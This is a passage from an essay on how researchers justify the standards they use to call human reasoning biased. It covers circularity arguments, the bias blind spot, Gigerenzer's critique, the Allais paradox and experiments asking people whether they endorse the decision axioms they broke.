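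Stich instead judges ways of reasoning by other things that people care about, which often include having true beliefs, predicting and controlling nature, and being happy. A way of reasoning that serves one of these aims may not serve the others. His view is pluralist because it allows several legitimate measures of good reasoning, and relativist because the best way to reason depends on what the reasoner values. Some ways of reasoning can still be better than others. A gambler who wants accurate predictions will do better without the gambler's fallacy, whatever the gambler's community thinks of it. But if one person wants true beliefs above all and another wants comforting ones, Stich offers no higher standard to decide between them. A finding of bias would then be incomplete until the researcher named the aim that the reasoning failed to serve.

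### Rationality as a local custom

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats rationality itself as a custom. In this theory, people fundamentally act by continuing patterns learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text, rather than by maximising anything. They in effect ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this. A norm exists where a community regularly approves or disapproves of some behaviour. Listing one's options, estimating their consequences and choosing the option with the highest expected value is one such norm. Economists and managers learn and enforce it, for instance by rejecting a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility.

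Other communities get good results in other ways. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, make bows that provide most of their meat. A study by Jacob Harris and colleagues found that expert bow makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in the design, and that most explained their choices as the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them.

Leibo and colleagues call their view of rationality descriptive, and it has some appeal as a description because it would explain why violating an axiom counts as a serious fault in economics but goes unnoticed in disciplines that prefer a good narrative. They argue that it is simpler than theories that assume people maximise utility, but simplicity is a reason to accept it as an account of behaviour, not as a guide to how people should reason. As a standard, it would make anyone who defied the dominant norms irrational by definition, which is also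 a problem with deferring to experts. It would also imply that a student who learned the gambler's fallacy from Coppée was rational to use it.

Leibo and colleagues write as if some answers are wrong whatever the custom. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. They call the popular answer, that the ball costs 10 cents, incorrect. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, and social approval could not change that sum. They also allow that some communities, scientists above all, choose which of their norms to keep based on evidence from the physical world, and that norms can gain strength by leading to successful predictions. Predictive success is a good reason to prefer some customs to others, but a critic could use it as the standard without mentioning custom.

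## The circularity in judging bias with judgement that may be biased

People chose the rules of reasoning with the same minds that psychologists report to be biased. A critic can turn this into an argument against any finding of bias:

1. A judgement counts as biased only by comparison with a standard.
2. People choose the standard, and they use human judgement to do it.
3. Findings of bias are a reason to distrust human judgement.
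4. A finding of bias therefore has no support that is independent of the judgement it casts doubt on.

This argument can be based on four problems. First, researchers may need a rule to identify the right answers, but also need some right answers to identify the right rule. Second, any defence of a rule may have to use that rule. Third, there may be no way to check the reliability of a faculty such as memory or reasoning without using that faculty. Fourth, the psychologists who study a bias may have it themselves.

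### Rules and right answers

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described the problem of the criterion, and Montaigne revived it in the 1500s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces it to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. The twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm saw three ways to respond. Particularists start from some truths and look for a rule that fits them. Methodists start from a rule and use it to sort truths from falsehoods. Sceptics give up on both questions. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, including the sceptics, who assume that neither question can be answered independently of the other. He preferred particularism because "we do know many things, after all", which is what particularists already assume.

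Kahneman and Tversky worked mostly as methodists, starting from the conjunction rule and using it to judge people's answers to the Linda problem, whereas Cohen started from people's intuitions. In reflective equilibrium, rules and intuitions can each be revised in light of the other. But the problem of the criterion applies equally to chemistry and to the claim that people reason well, so it gives no special reason to doubt findings of bias.

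### Using a rule to justify itself

Induction is the practice of expecting what has happened so far to go on happening. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, Hume thought any argument for induction from experience would be circular, because it would use induction's past success to conclude that induction will work in the future.

Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, use an older argument to show that this circle is worthless. Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. Suppose that the sun has risen on each of the last 1,000 mornings. An inductive forecaster predicted every sunrise, and a counterinductive forecaster predicted darkness every time. Each can now defend their own rule:

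| | Induction | Counterinduction |
|---|---|---|
| Record | It has always succeeded. | It has always failed. |
| Rule | What has always happened will continue. | What has always happened will stop. |
| Conclusion | It will succeed tomorrow. | It will succeed tomorrow. |

Both records are accurate, and both conclusions follow by the rule under discussion, but the sun cannot both rise and not rise tomorrow. Anyone who thinks the first argument supports induction must therefore accept that the second supports counterinduction. Schurz and Hertwig add the example of a person who trusts God's voice blindly because God's voice tells them to.

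The argument defeats the idea that a rule can be supported by an argument that relies on it. It shows that this defence of induction would look just as good if induction were unreliable, but not that induction is unreliable. Schurz and Hertwig also use it against reflective equilibrium. I think it is less decisive there, because a counterinductor in equilibrium would have to expect bread to stop nourishing people just because it has always nourished them.

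Nobody is known to reason like that, but such a mind is possible, so the argument does succeed against the view that equilibrium is what *makes* a rule correct. The argument leaves the problem of the criterion unchanged, and it has no bearing on biased researchers who can check their work by other methods.

### Using a faculty to certify itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined such attempts and was mostly optimistic about them. In the main example, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, someone tests sense perception by collecting many beliefs based on it and counting how many are true, but they have to look and listen again to find out. Alston held that this can still justify trusting perception,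 provided that perception is in fact reliable. But he recognised that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. If it were reliable, its record could show that too, so the method doesn't help anyone tell a good source from a bad one.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, who has never tested her car's fuel gauge. Whenever it shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such notes, she decides that the gauge is reliable. A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect score, so the score is no evidence that her gauge is reliable.

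Barnett argues that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a questionable source about itself, because nobody should rely on a questionable source about anything. On this view, whether to rely on a source depends on the reasons to trust or distrust it. Research on bias gives reasons to distrust particular kinds of judgement. The Linda experiments, for example, give readers a reason to distrust their first impressions of probability, and consulting more first impressions cannot restore their confidence. Readers can still count cases, because the experiments give no reason to distrust counting.

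### Does the claim that people are biased undermine itself?

Step 3 of the argument treats human judgement as a single thing. Mugg and Khalidi (2021), in *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, discuss an argument that makes the same assumption. According to that argument, if people are irrational, they should not trust their reasoning, including the reasoning that led them to believe they are irrational. Edward Stein rejected this argument in 1997 because people who use a faulty principle in some contexts need not use it in all of them. Psychologists typically use one part of human reasoning to test another. But Stein admitted that it can be hard to tell which principles a scientist is relying on.

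Some evidence of bias requires very little trust in anyone's judgement. The two groups who estimated Turkey's population gave medians that were far apart, so at least one median must be wrong. A reader can see this without trusting either group or knowing the population. The claim that people rely too much on resemblance when they judge probabilities does not undermine its own evidence, as the claim that *all* reasoning is unreliable would. Even if a claim of bias did undermine its own evidence, whether people reason well would remain an open question.

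### Repair from within

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) similarly argues that people have to examine their brains with the brains they have, and that they should do so as thoroughly as they can, without exempting any assumption.

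Yudkowsky does not accept all circular reasoning. If a sheet of paper says "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom weighs 20 grams", believing it would be no way to learn about helium, because nothing about helium affected what someone wrote there. A mind shaped by evolution and experience has had contact with the world, so there is a plausible account of how it could come to be right, though Yudkowsky accepts that this account itself depends on induction. He offers no exact test for telling good circular reasoning from bad and leaves that to common sense.

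His example of an urn shows why contact with the world matters. Someone draws nine balls, three red and six white. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely at the start, the next ball has a 4/11 chance of being red. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour and none went back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. Bayes' theorem gives both answers. Before any draws the chance was a half in each case, so seeing few red balls lowers it in one urn and raises it in the other. People must find out which kind of urn they are drawing from, and they can only do that with the reasoning they already have.

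Schurz and Hertwig allow that reasoning can have value if it is only partly circular. Suppose a reader decides that a smudged word in a letter is "ship" because the letter seems to be about a voyage, and then counts the word as further evidence of a voyage. This is partly circular, but the smudge still provides some independent support because it could have looked nothing like "ship".

*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) defends a larger loop, in which a deductive argument justifies induction for one purpose and an inductive argument justifies deduction for another. Neither argument is supposed to be circular, because the purposes differ. The paper does not claim to justify the two together, so it offers little to someone who doubts both.

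### Checks that are partly independent

Schurz and Hertwig say that modus ponens (if A then B; A; therefore B) rests on a proof that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, not on intuition. The philosopher Susan Haack doubted that such proofs are independent of the rule they justify, as Achille Varzi explains in a review of her *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic* (1996). The proof is itself an instance of modus ponens: if "A" and "if A then B" are both true, then B is true; they are both true; therefore B is true. Haack showed that one can defend in the same way an invalid rule she called "modus morons" (if A then B; B; therefore A).

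Going through the possible cases separates the two rules better:

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Both premises of modus ponens are true only in the first row, where its conclusion, B, is also true. Both premises of modus morons are true in the first and third rows, but its conclusion, A, is false in the third. Reading the table takes some logic, so Haack's point still applies to anyone who hopes to justify logic without assuming any. But the reader doesn't have to rely on intuitions about the two rules, which were what people disagreed about. The table also doesn't show whether "if" has this meaning in ordinary conversation.

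Another check is to compare predictions with outcomes, because whether it rains tomorrow does not depend on what the forecaster finds convincing. Schurz and Hertwig base their measure of cognitive success on such comparisons. People still have to choose which predictions to score and how heavily to penalise each error, and they need induction to infer that a method with a good record will keep doing well. A counterinductor, who expects past patterns to reverse, could take a method's 1,000 failures as a reason to expect it to succeed. This problem hardly matters in disputes about bias, because both sides already rely on induction.

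The circularity is therefore worse for some standards than for others. A census can correct an estimate of Turkey's population, and counting can confirm the conjunction rule. The axioms of choice depend much more on judgement, because no count or event shows that someone who prefers €3,000 for certain to a chance of a larger sum, but switches when both chances are smaller, has made a mistake.

### When agreement is evidence

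Suppose a thermometer shows 23 °C and its owner suspects a fault. She borrows 25 others, each typically wrong by about 1 °C, and their average is 20 °C. If their errors are independent, the high readings tend to cancel the low ones, and the average is typically wrong by only 0.2 °C. She can conclude that her thermometer reads about three degrees too high, although she had no reason to trust any one of the others to within 0.2 °C.

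Now suppose that the 25 came from one factory, which printed every scale three degrees too low. They would agree with one another just as closely, and her own thermometer could be the accurate one. In general,

expected squared error of the average = s² + e²/n,

where s is the error that all the thermometers share, e is the typical size of their individual errors and n is the number of thermometers. Adding more of them shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With s = 3, e = 1 and n = 25, the average is still wrong by about three degrees. She would learn more from one thermometer of a different make, or from putting her own in melting ice.

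Agreement among people is also weak evidence when the same thing could have misled them all. A large majority ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", but Linda's description probably misled them all in one direction. The conjunction rule has better support because someone can reach it by counting people, by working out which bets would win or by deriving it from the axioms of probability. These methods share some basic logic, but each would have to fail in a different way for all three to produce the same mistake.

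Science gets much of its reliability from combining people and methods. Mugg and Khalidi point out that peer review and replication help less when scientists share a blind spot than when their blind spots differ. Training does not fully protect against bias either, since studies have found physicians as prone as novices to neglecting base rates.

### Researchers who may share the bias

Some research on bias seems to give a more specific reason to doubt its own findings. Raymond Nickerson argued in a 1998 review that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is strong and widespread, but he admitted that his review might be an example of it. Mugg and Khalidi see a paradox in such cases. If the bias exists, it has probably distorted the research, so the research is not good evidence for the bias. But a critic who rejects the research for this reason has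 admitted that the bias exists.

A report of a bias can be good evidence that the bias exists even if the bias helped to produce the report, so the paradox is weaker than it looks on that question. Suppose that researchers with confirmation bias would report finding it 90% of the time, and that researchers without it would report it by mistake 5% of the time. Starting from even odds, a report raises the probability that the bias exists to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. If journals reward such findings so strongly that unbiased researchers would report them 60% of the time, the probability is only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. In both cases, the report is a poor guide to how strong the bias is, since biased researchers may well exaggerate it.

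Mugg and Khalidi make a similar distinction between whether a bias exists and how widespread it is. They find the paradox harder to escape with the "inherence heuristic", a supposed tendency to explain things by their inner nature and overlook their history. For example, people say we drink orange juice at breakfast because it smells refreshing, when a marketing campaign in the 1920s had more to do with it. The psychologists who proposed the heuristic explained this behaviour by an inner feature of the mind, so their own explanation could be an instance of the same tendency. A critic can still object that the evidence does not support their explanation, and need not say why they were drawn to it.

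A bias creates this difficulty only if it affects scientific reasoning, is hard to avoid and arises in contexts similar to that of the research. Mugg and Khalidi think anchoring and base-rate neglect probably don't meet these conditions. A psychologist who knows about base rates can simply include them in the calculation.

### The bias blind spot

People are not good at noticing when they need such precautions. In 2002 Emily Pronin and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of biases and asked how susceptible they and others were. Participants rated themselves as less susceptible than average Americans, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport, depending on the study. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that later researchers replicated this "bias blind spot", including in preregistered experiments, and that a 2012 study extended the work to classic cognitive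 biases such as base-rate neglect.

The standard here is arithmetical. Any one traveller may be less biased than average, but a group of travellers cannot on average be less biased than its average member. The ratings alone do not show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, suggests that both happen, since people recognise and even overestimate bias in everyone but themselves. She gives two main reasons besides the wish to look good. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although bias often operates unconsciously. They also believe they see reality directly, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is biased.

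A psychologist who finds a rule obvious could easily make the second mistake about participants who break it. This is an extrapolation, since the people in these studies were not judging their own research. But it is a good reason for someone who doubts the standard to check the analysis.

### The "bias bias"

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, accuses researchers of seeing systematic biases where there is only random error or no verifiable error at all. For example, most people think that the coin-flip sequence heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely than HHH. Researchers counted this as a mistake, because each sequence has a one in eight chance of coming up in three flips. But in four flips, HHT appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible outcomes, and HHH in only 3. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHT is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH. People who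 have watched longer series may have correctly learned that a run of heads ending in tails is more likely to appear than an equally long sequence of only heads.

Whether their answer is correct depends on the question. Gigerenzer grants that their answer is wrong when the sequence is the whole series, and that the gambler's fallacy is a mistake. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 study, participants compared exact birth orders in families of six children, so each sequence was the whole series. Gigerenzer's calculation may explain where the intuition comes from, but it doesn't make those answers right.

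He has a stronger case about a study in which 39 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from 41 causes. The students seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Random error alone can produce this pattern, through regression to the mean. When researchers repeated the study and predicted the true figures from the estimates, instead of the estimates from the true figures, the biases seemed to reverse. The original pattern is therefore not good evidence of bias, though there could still be some systematic error.

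Gigerenzer's third example is a choice between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone, but they prefer the gamble when they read that 400 "will die" under the first programme. In several studies this difference disappeared when the description gave both numbers, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Gigerenzer infers that people had been sensibly filling in missing information. But the difference might also disappear if people had been swayed by whichever outcome they read about, since the full description mentions both the gain and the loss.

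Gigerenzer also suggests motives for the bias bias. After an Alaskan jury awarded $5.3 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1994, Exxon quietly funded research that questioned jurors' abilities. Such a motive is a reason to check a study, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Mugg and Khalidi cite more direct evidence of a distorted picture. A 1984 analysis found that papers reporting biases received significantly more citations than papers that did not, and 80 psychologists in the field tended to remember the unfavourable results better.

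Mugg and Khalidi object that Gigerenzer is also attributing a bias to other people and may be too ready to do so. This objection does not affect his calculations, which anyone can check by listing the 16 outcomes, but it does affect his claim that researchers have a general tendency to find too many biases. He chose a few well-known cases from a list of about 175, much as the researchers he criticises chose unusual questions about cities. Establishing a tendency would require drawing published studies at random and counting both the biases that researchers reported wrongly and the ones they missed.

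## Asking people whether they accept the rule they broke

A researcher who doubts her right to impose a standard can ask participants whether they accept it. In this endorsement test, she shows them a rule that their answers broke, or an argument for the rule, and asks whether they accept it and want to change their answers. Kahneman and Tversky did this with the squash players, and again when they asked students whether they accepted the conjunction rule. The test matters most for the axioms of choice, because researchers can't confirm those with a census or a count.

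Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, quote the economist Itzhak Gilboa's definition of rationality, which is based on this test. Behaviour is rational for a person who does not wish to change it "when confronted with the analysis of her behaviour". Two people can therefore make the same choice, one rationally and the other not, and breaking an axiom is an error only for someone who would reverse the choice. The best-known person to do so is the American statistician Leonard Savage, who reversed a choice that broke his own axiom.

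### The Allais choices

At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais asked Savage over lunch to make two hypothetical choices. The amounts below are in millions of French francs and come from *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019).

- In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays 100 for certain. Gamble 2 pays 500 with a probability of 0.10, 100 with a probability of 0.89, and nothing with a probability of 0.01.
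- In the second choice, Gamble 3 pays 100 with a probability of 0.11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays 500 with a probability of 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Gamble 1 is appealing because it guarantees a fortune, while Gamble 2 carries a small risk of winning nothing. In the second choice, winning nothing is the most likely result either way, so it seems sensible to accept a one percentage point lower chance of winning for a prize five times as large.

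Expected utility theory rules this pair out, much as it ruled out the preferences about €3,000 and €4,000. With u again standing for value, preferring Gamble 1 means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 means 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100). The other preference implies the reverse inequality, so no values of u fit both preferences.

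The idea behind the prohibition is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that result should make no difference to the choice between them. According to Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Savage stated the principle only informally, to motivate two of his formal axioms. His preferences at lunch broke one of those two, which he labelled P2. A lottery with 100 numbered tickets shows how:

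| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not influence either choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

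Savage used this picture in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to explain why he changed his mind. He asked himself whether he would swap an outright gift of the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers, but wrote that in reversing his preference "I have corrected an error".

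Allais gave only probabilities, not ticket numbers. Gamble 4 could also have paid out on tickets 12 to 21. Gambles 3 and 4 would then no longer have the same payoffs on tickets 12 to 100, and the principle would not apply to them directly. Savage's argument therefore also assumes that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not which tickets carry them. Mongin finds a similar hidden assumption in the usual derivation of the paradox, which treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

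Allais thought the axiom was at fault. Mongin stresses that Allais offered the example as an argument about "the rational man", not as evidence of what ordinary people do, though its use as evidence later made it famous. In the discussion reprinted as Savage (2016), *Allais's paradox*, Savage begins by granting that introspection about such choices suggests the principle is "normatively unsatisfactory". He shared Allais's intuition but disagreed with him about whether it should survive reflection.

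### Arguing with the participants

In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 participants a version of Allais's choices. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. This counted against Savage's idea that people would see their first answers as errors, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

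Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 participants at the University of Osnabrück and published the results in 2024. Each participant made 32 choices between gambles, and a random draw picked one of the 32 to pay out for real. Average earnings were about €13. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers and that nobody had to follow the economists whose argument they read. The participants' choices before and after the arguments were as follows:

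| First choices | Argument they read | Participants | Then followed the principle | Then broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who broke the principle hardly changed, from 60 before the arguments to 61 after, but the way they broke it did change. At first, about as many gave Allais's answers as gave the reverse (the riskier gamble in the first choice and the safer one in the second). Afterwards, 50 gave Allais's answers and only 11 gave the reverse, for which nobody seems to have a defence.

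Humphrey and Kruse conclude that it can be reasonable to violate the principle, but the individual figures support a weaker conclusion. After reading one argument, more than half of those who had broken the principle followed it, and more than a third of those who had followed it broke it. By Gilboa's definition, 32 people had been wrong to break the principle and 33 had been wrong to obey it. Some of these changes may be random, since people often choose differently when they see the same gambles again, and no group chose twice without reading an argument. Only 28 of the 147 people broke the principle both times and 54 followed it both times, so participants did not generally reject or endorse it.

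### Choosing a rule in advance

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about rules before showing them any gambles. Their 110 laboratory participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They could have the rule applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. For example, someone who had transitivity applied and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C.

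Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, the screen showed the choices and the rule side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

People might pick any rule that an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. The table gives the share of participants who picked each rule and what they did when their choices conflicted with it. It leaves out a few cases in which people changed their choices but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the choices and the rule.

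| Rule | Picked the rule | Changed choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is also chosen from two | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: a lottery with better chances of winning more is chosen | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
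| Branch independence: replacing a part that both options share changes nothing | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: the same choice gets the same answer | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six axioms together | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites together | about 10% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices, they usually kept the axiom. They usually dropped the rule if it stated the opposite of an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by the violators' own standards. They add that wanting to follow an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. People broke the axioms they had picked in 30% of the tests and those they had not picked in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

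The evidence is weakest for independence and branch independence, the two axioms that Savage's first answers to Allais violated. Participants left almost half of their conflicts with independence unresolved, and the figures for branch independence come from only 22 conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter experiment on independence with 500 people online. Three quarters picked the axiom and one quarter picked its opposite, which is some sign of its appeal. But people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%, so their revisions are not evidence that independence is a good rule.

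In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, examining each axiom separately and preventing people with many violations from counting more than others. People still preferred each of the six axioms to its opposite. However, they were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, where the difference was statistically clear. For the other four, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that none exists, because so few people had picked the opposites. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of consistency, and eight involved the opposite of branch independence.

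They then tested the axiom of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. People who had picked the axiom and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for people who had picked and broken its opposite. The original finding held, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. The online participants were also far less selective about rules than the laboratory participants, with 78% picking the axiom and 51% picking its opposite.

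### Showing people a reason to break the rule

The coloured circles gave participants no hint of why anyone might want to break an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this with choices in which breaking an axiom could spare a person from regret. One of them tests dominance:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
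| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better by the dominance rule. But in the last column, a person who picked the first lottery gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. Someone who fears that regret has a reason to pick the second.

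Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment in Bonn with 237 participants and four axioms: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and they did not offer absurd opposites, whose presence might have made the axioms look good by comparison. All participants could revise every relevant choice, even if they had declined the axiom or never broken it. The share who wanted the assistant ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence.

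The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person in the end accepted the axiom and changed their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person in the end declined the axiom and still broke it. Of the 948 pairs of a person and an axiom, 240 fitted one of these descriptions, and 167 of those (70%) were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance, where the two were about equal.

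"Intentional" is a strong word for what these people did. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the assistant at the start and never changed that decision. Some surely rejected the axiom, but others may have liked it and still wanted to make their own choices, or may have clicked through the revision screens without much thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck had warned that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice.

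More than half of the 237 also broke the dominance rule at least once. When the researchers showed the same lotteries to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, nobody broke it. The original layout may have hidden the better lottery. Equally, the plain lists may have removed the reason for regret, because they no longer showed what the other lottery would have paid in each case.

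### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had picked the axiom in advance. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of clear-cut violations that were intentional fell from 91% to 63% for branch independence, from 75% to 45% for consistency, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. The restriction makes sense for testing whether people follow rules they have adopted, but it is a poor way to find out whether people who break a rule accept it, because it leaves out those most likely to reject it.

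The experiments also differed in what they presented to participants. Participants in Ohio compared their choices with an abstract rule and never heard the case for breaking it. In Osnabrück, the 87 participants who had followed the sure-thing principle heard Allais's case against it, and 31 adopted his answers. People can approve of an abstract rule because nobody has mentioned its awkward consequences. They can also be persuaded by a concrete argument because it concerns only two gambles, and may not accept its underlying principle in other situations.

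Misunderstanding could push the results in either direction. People may pick a rule without grasping what it implies, or stick to a choice because they cannot see how it breaks the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck concede that they cannot reliably tell a failure to endorse a rule from a failure to understand it. Their participants most often left conflicts unresolved for dominance, independence and branch independence, the three axioms whose diagrams involved mixing lotteries.

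Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, but also that people who violate independence are rejecting it. The first of these rival explanations fits the Ohio data better. If participants were rejecting independence, they should have dropped it when their choices conflicted with it, but they did so in only 16% of conflicts. In Osnabrück, however, nearly half of the people who had broken the sure-thing principle broke it again after reading an explanation applied to their own choices. Gilboa's definition counts all of them as rational, including any who persisted because they had not understood the explanation.

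A wish to please the experimenter could explain some of the changes, but probably not most. If the participants in Osnabrück had obeyed whatever they read, both arguments should have worked equally well. Instead, Savage's converted 53% of its readers and Allais's 36%. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse compared people who read only the argument against their own choices with people who read both arguments, and the two groups switched equally often. The opposites in the Ohio experiment were a check on the same problem. This check worked well in the laboratory but much less well online, where many people accepted the opposites.

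Some differences probably come from the axioms themselves. Both analyses of the Ohio data suggest that people do want their choices to be transitive and to ignore irrelevant alternatives. There are serious arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, and people are correspondingly divided. Better reasoners do not seem more inclined to side with Savage. In the online experiment on independence, people with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

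### What gives the rule priority?

Suppose a woman accepts the sure-thing principle but chooses Gambles 1 and 4. Under Goodman's method, she could resolve the contradiction by giving up either the principle or one of the choices. A researcher who calls her choices the mistake needs a reason to favour the principle over them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck trust people's final decisions because by then people have seen the rule and the choices together, and so know more. That is a good reason to trust later decisions over earlier ones, but not to favour the rule over the choices, since a person who drops a rule after seeing what it implies also knows more than before. If anything, their participants knew less when they accepted a rule, which was shown as a diagram about unknown lotteries, than when they chose between lotteries they could see.

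A rule can help people notice an influence on their choices that they would reject. Someone who picked the worse lottery because the layout confused her will probably welcome the dominance rule. But someone who picked it to avoid regret was using the layout as information, and following the rule would mean ignoring something she cares about. The case for correcting a person therefore depends on why she made the choice, which we can't tell from the choice alone.

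She might also keep both the rule and the choice. A man who believes in keeping promises may still believe in it after breaking one to drive an injured child to hospital. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite a similar view from Gilboa and two colleagues, who think it natural for a rule to conflict with a single decision and see no general need to abandon either. This could explain some of the conflicts people left alone, although the instructions told participants not to pick a rule if they expected exceptions. Fatigue could explain others. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance.

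Savage's change of mind supports the rule less than it seems to. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason their way from believing that rationality requires something to doing it. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoids this difficulty because he did not start from a belief about what rationality requires. He looked at the tickets, judged that 89 of them made no difference, and asked which prize he would rather have on the other 11. His reason for preferring Gamble 3 was about tickets and prizes, and it would have been just as good if he had never written down an axiom.

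People will find that reason persuasive only if they agree that the other 89 tickets make no difference, which Allais disputed. Someone who chooses Gamble 2 over Gamble 1 and draws ticket 1 loses a fortune they could have had for certain. Someone who chooses Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 and draws the same ticket loses a prize they were unlikely to win anyway. Savage counted both results as "nothing". A person who finds the first much worse than the second can follow every step of his argument and still reject its premise.

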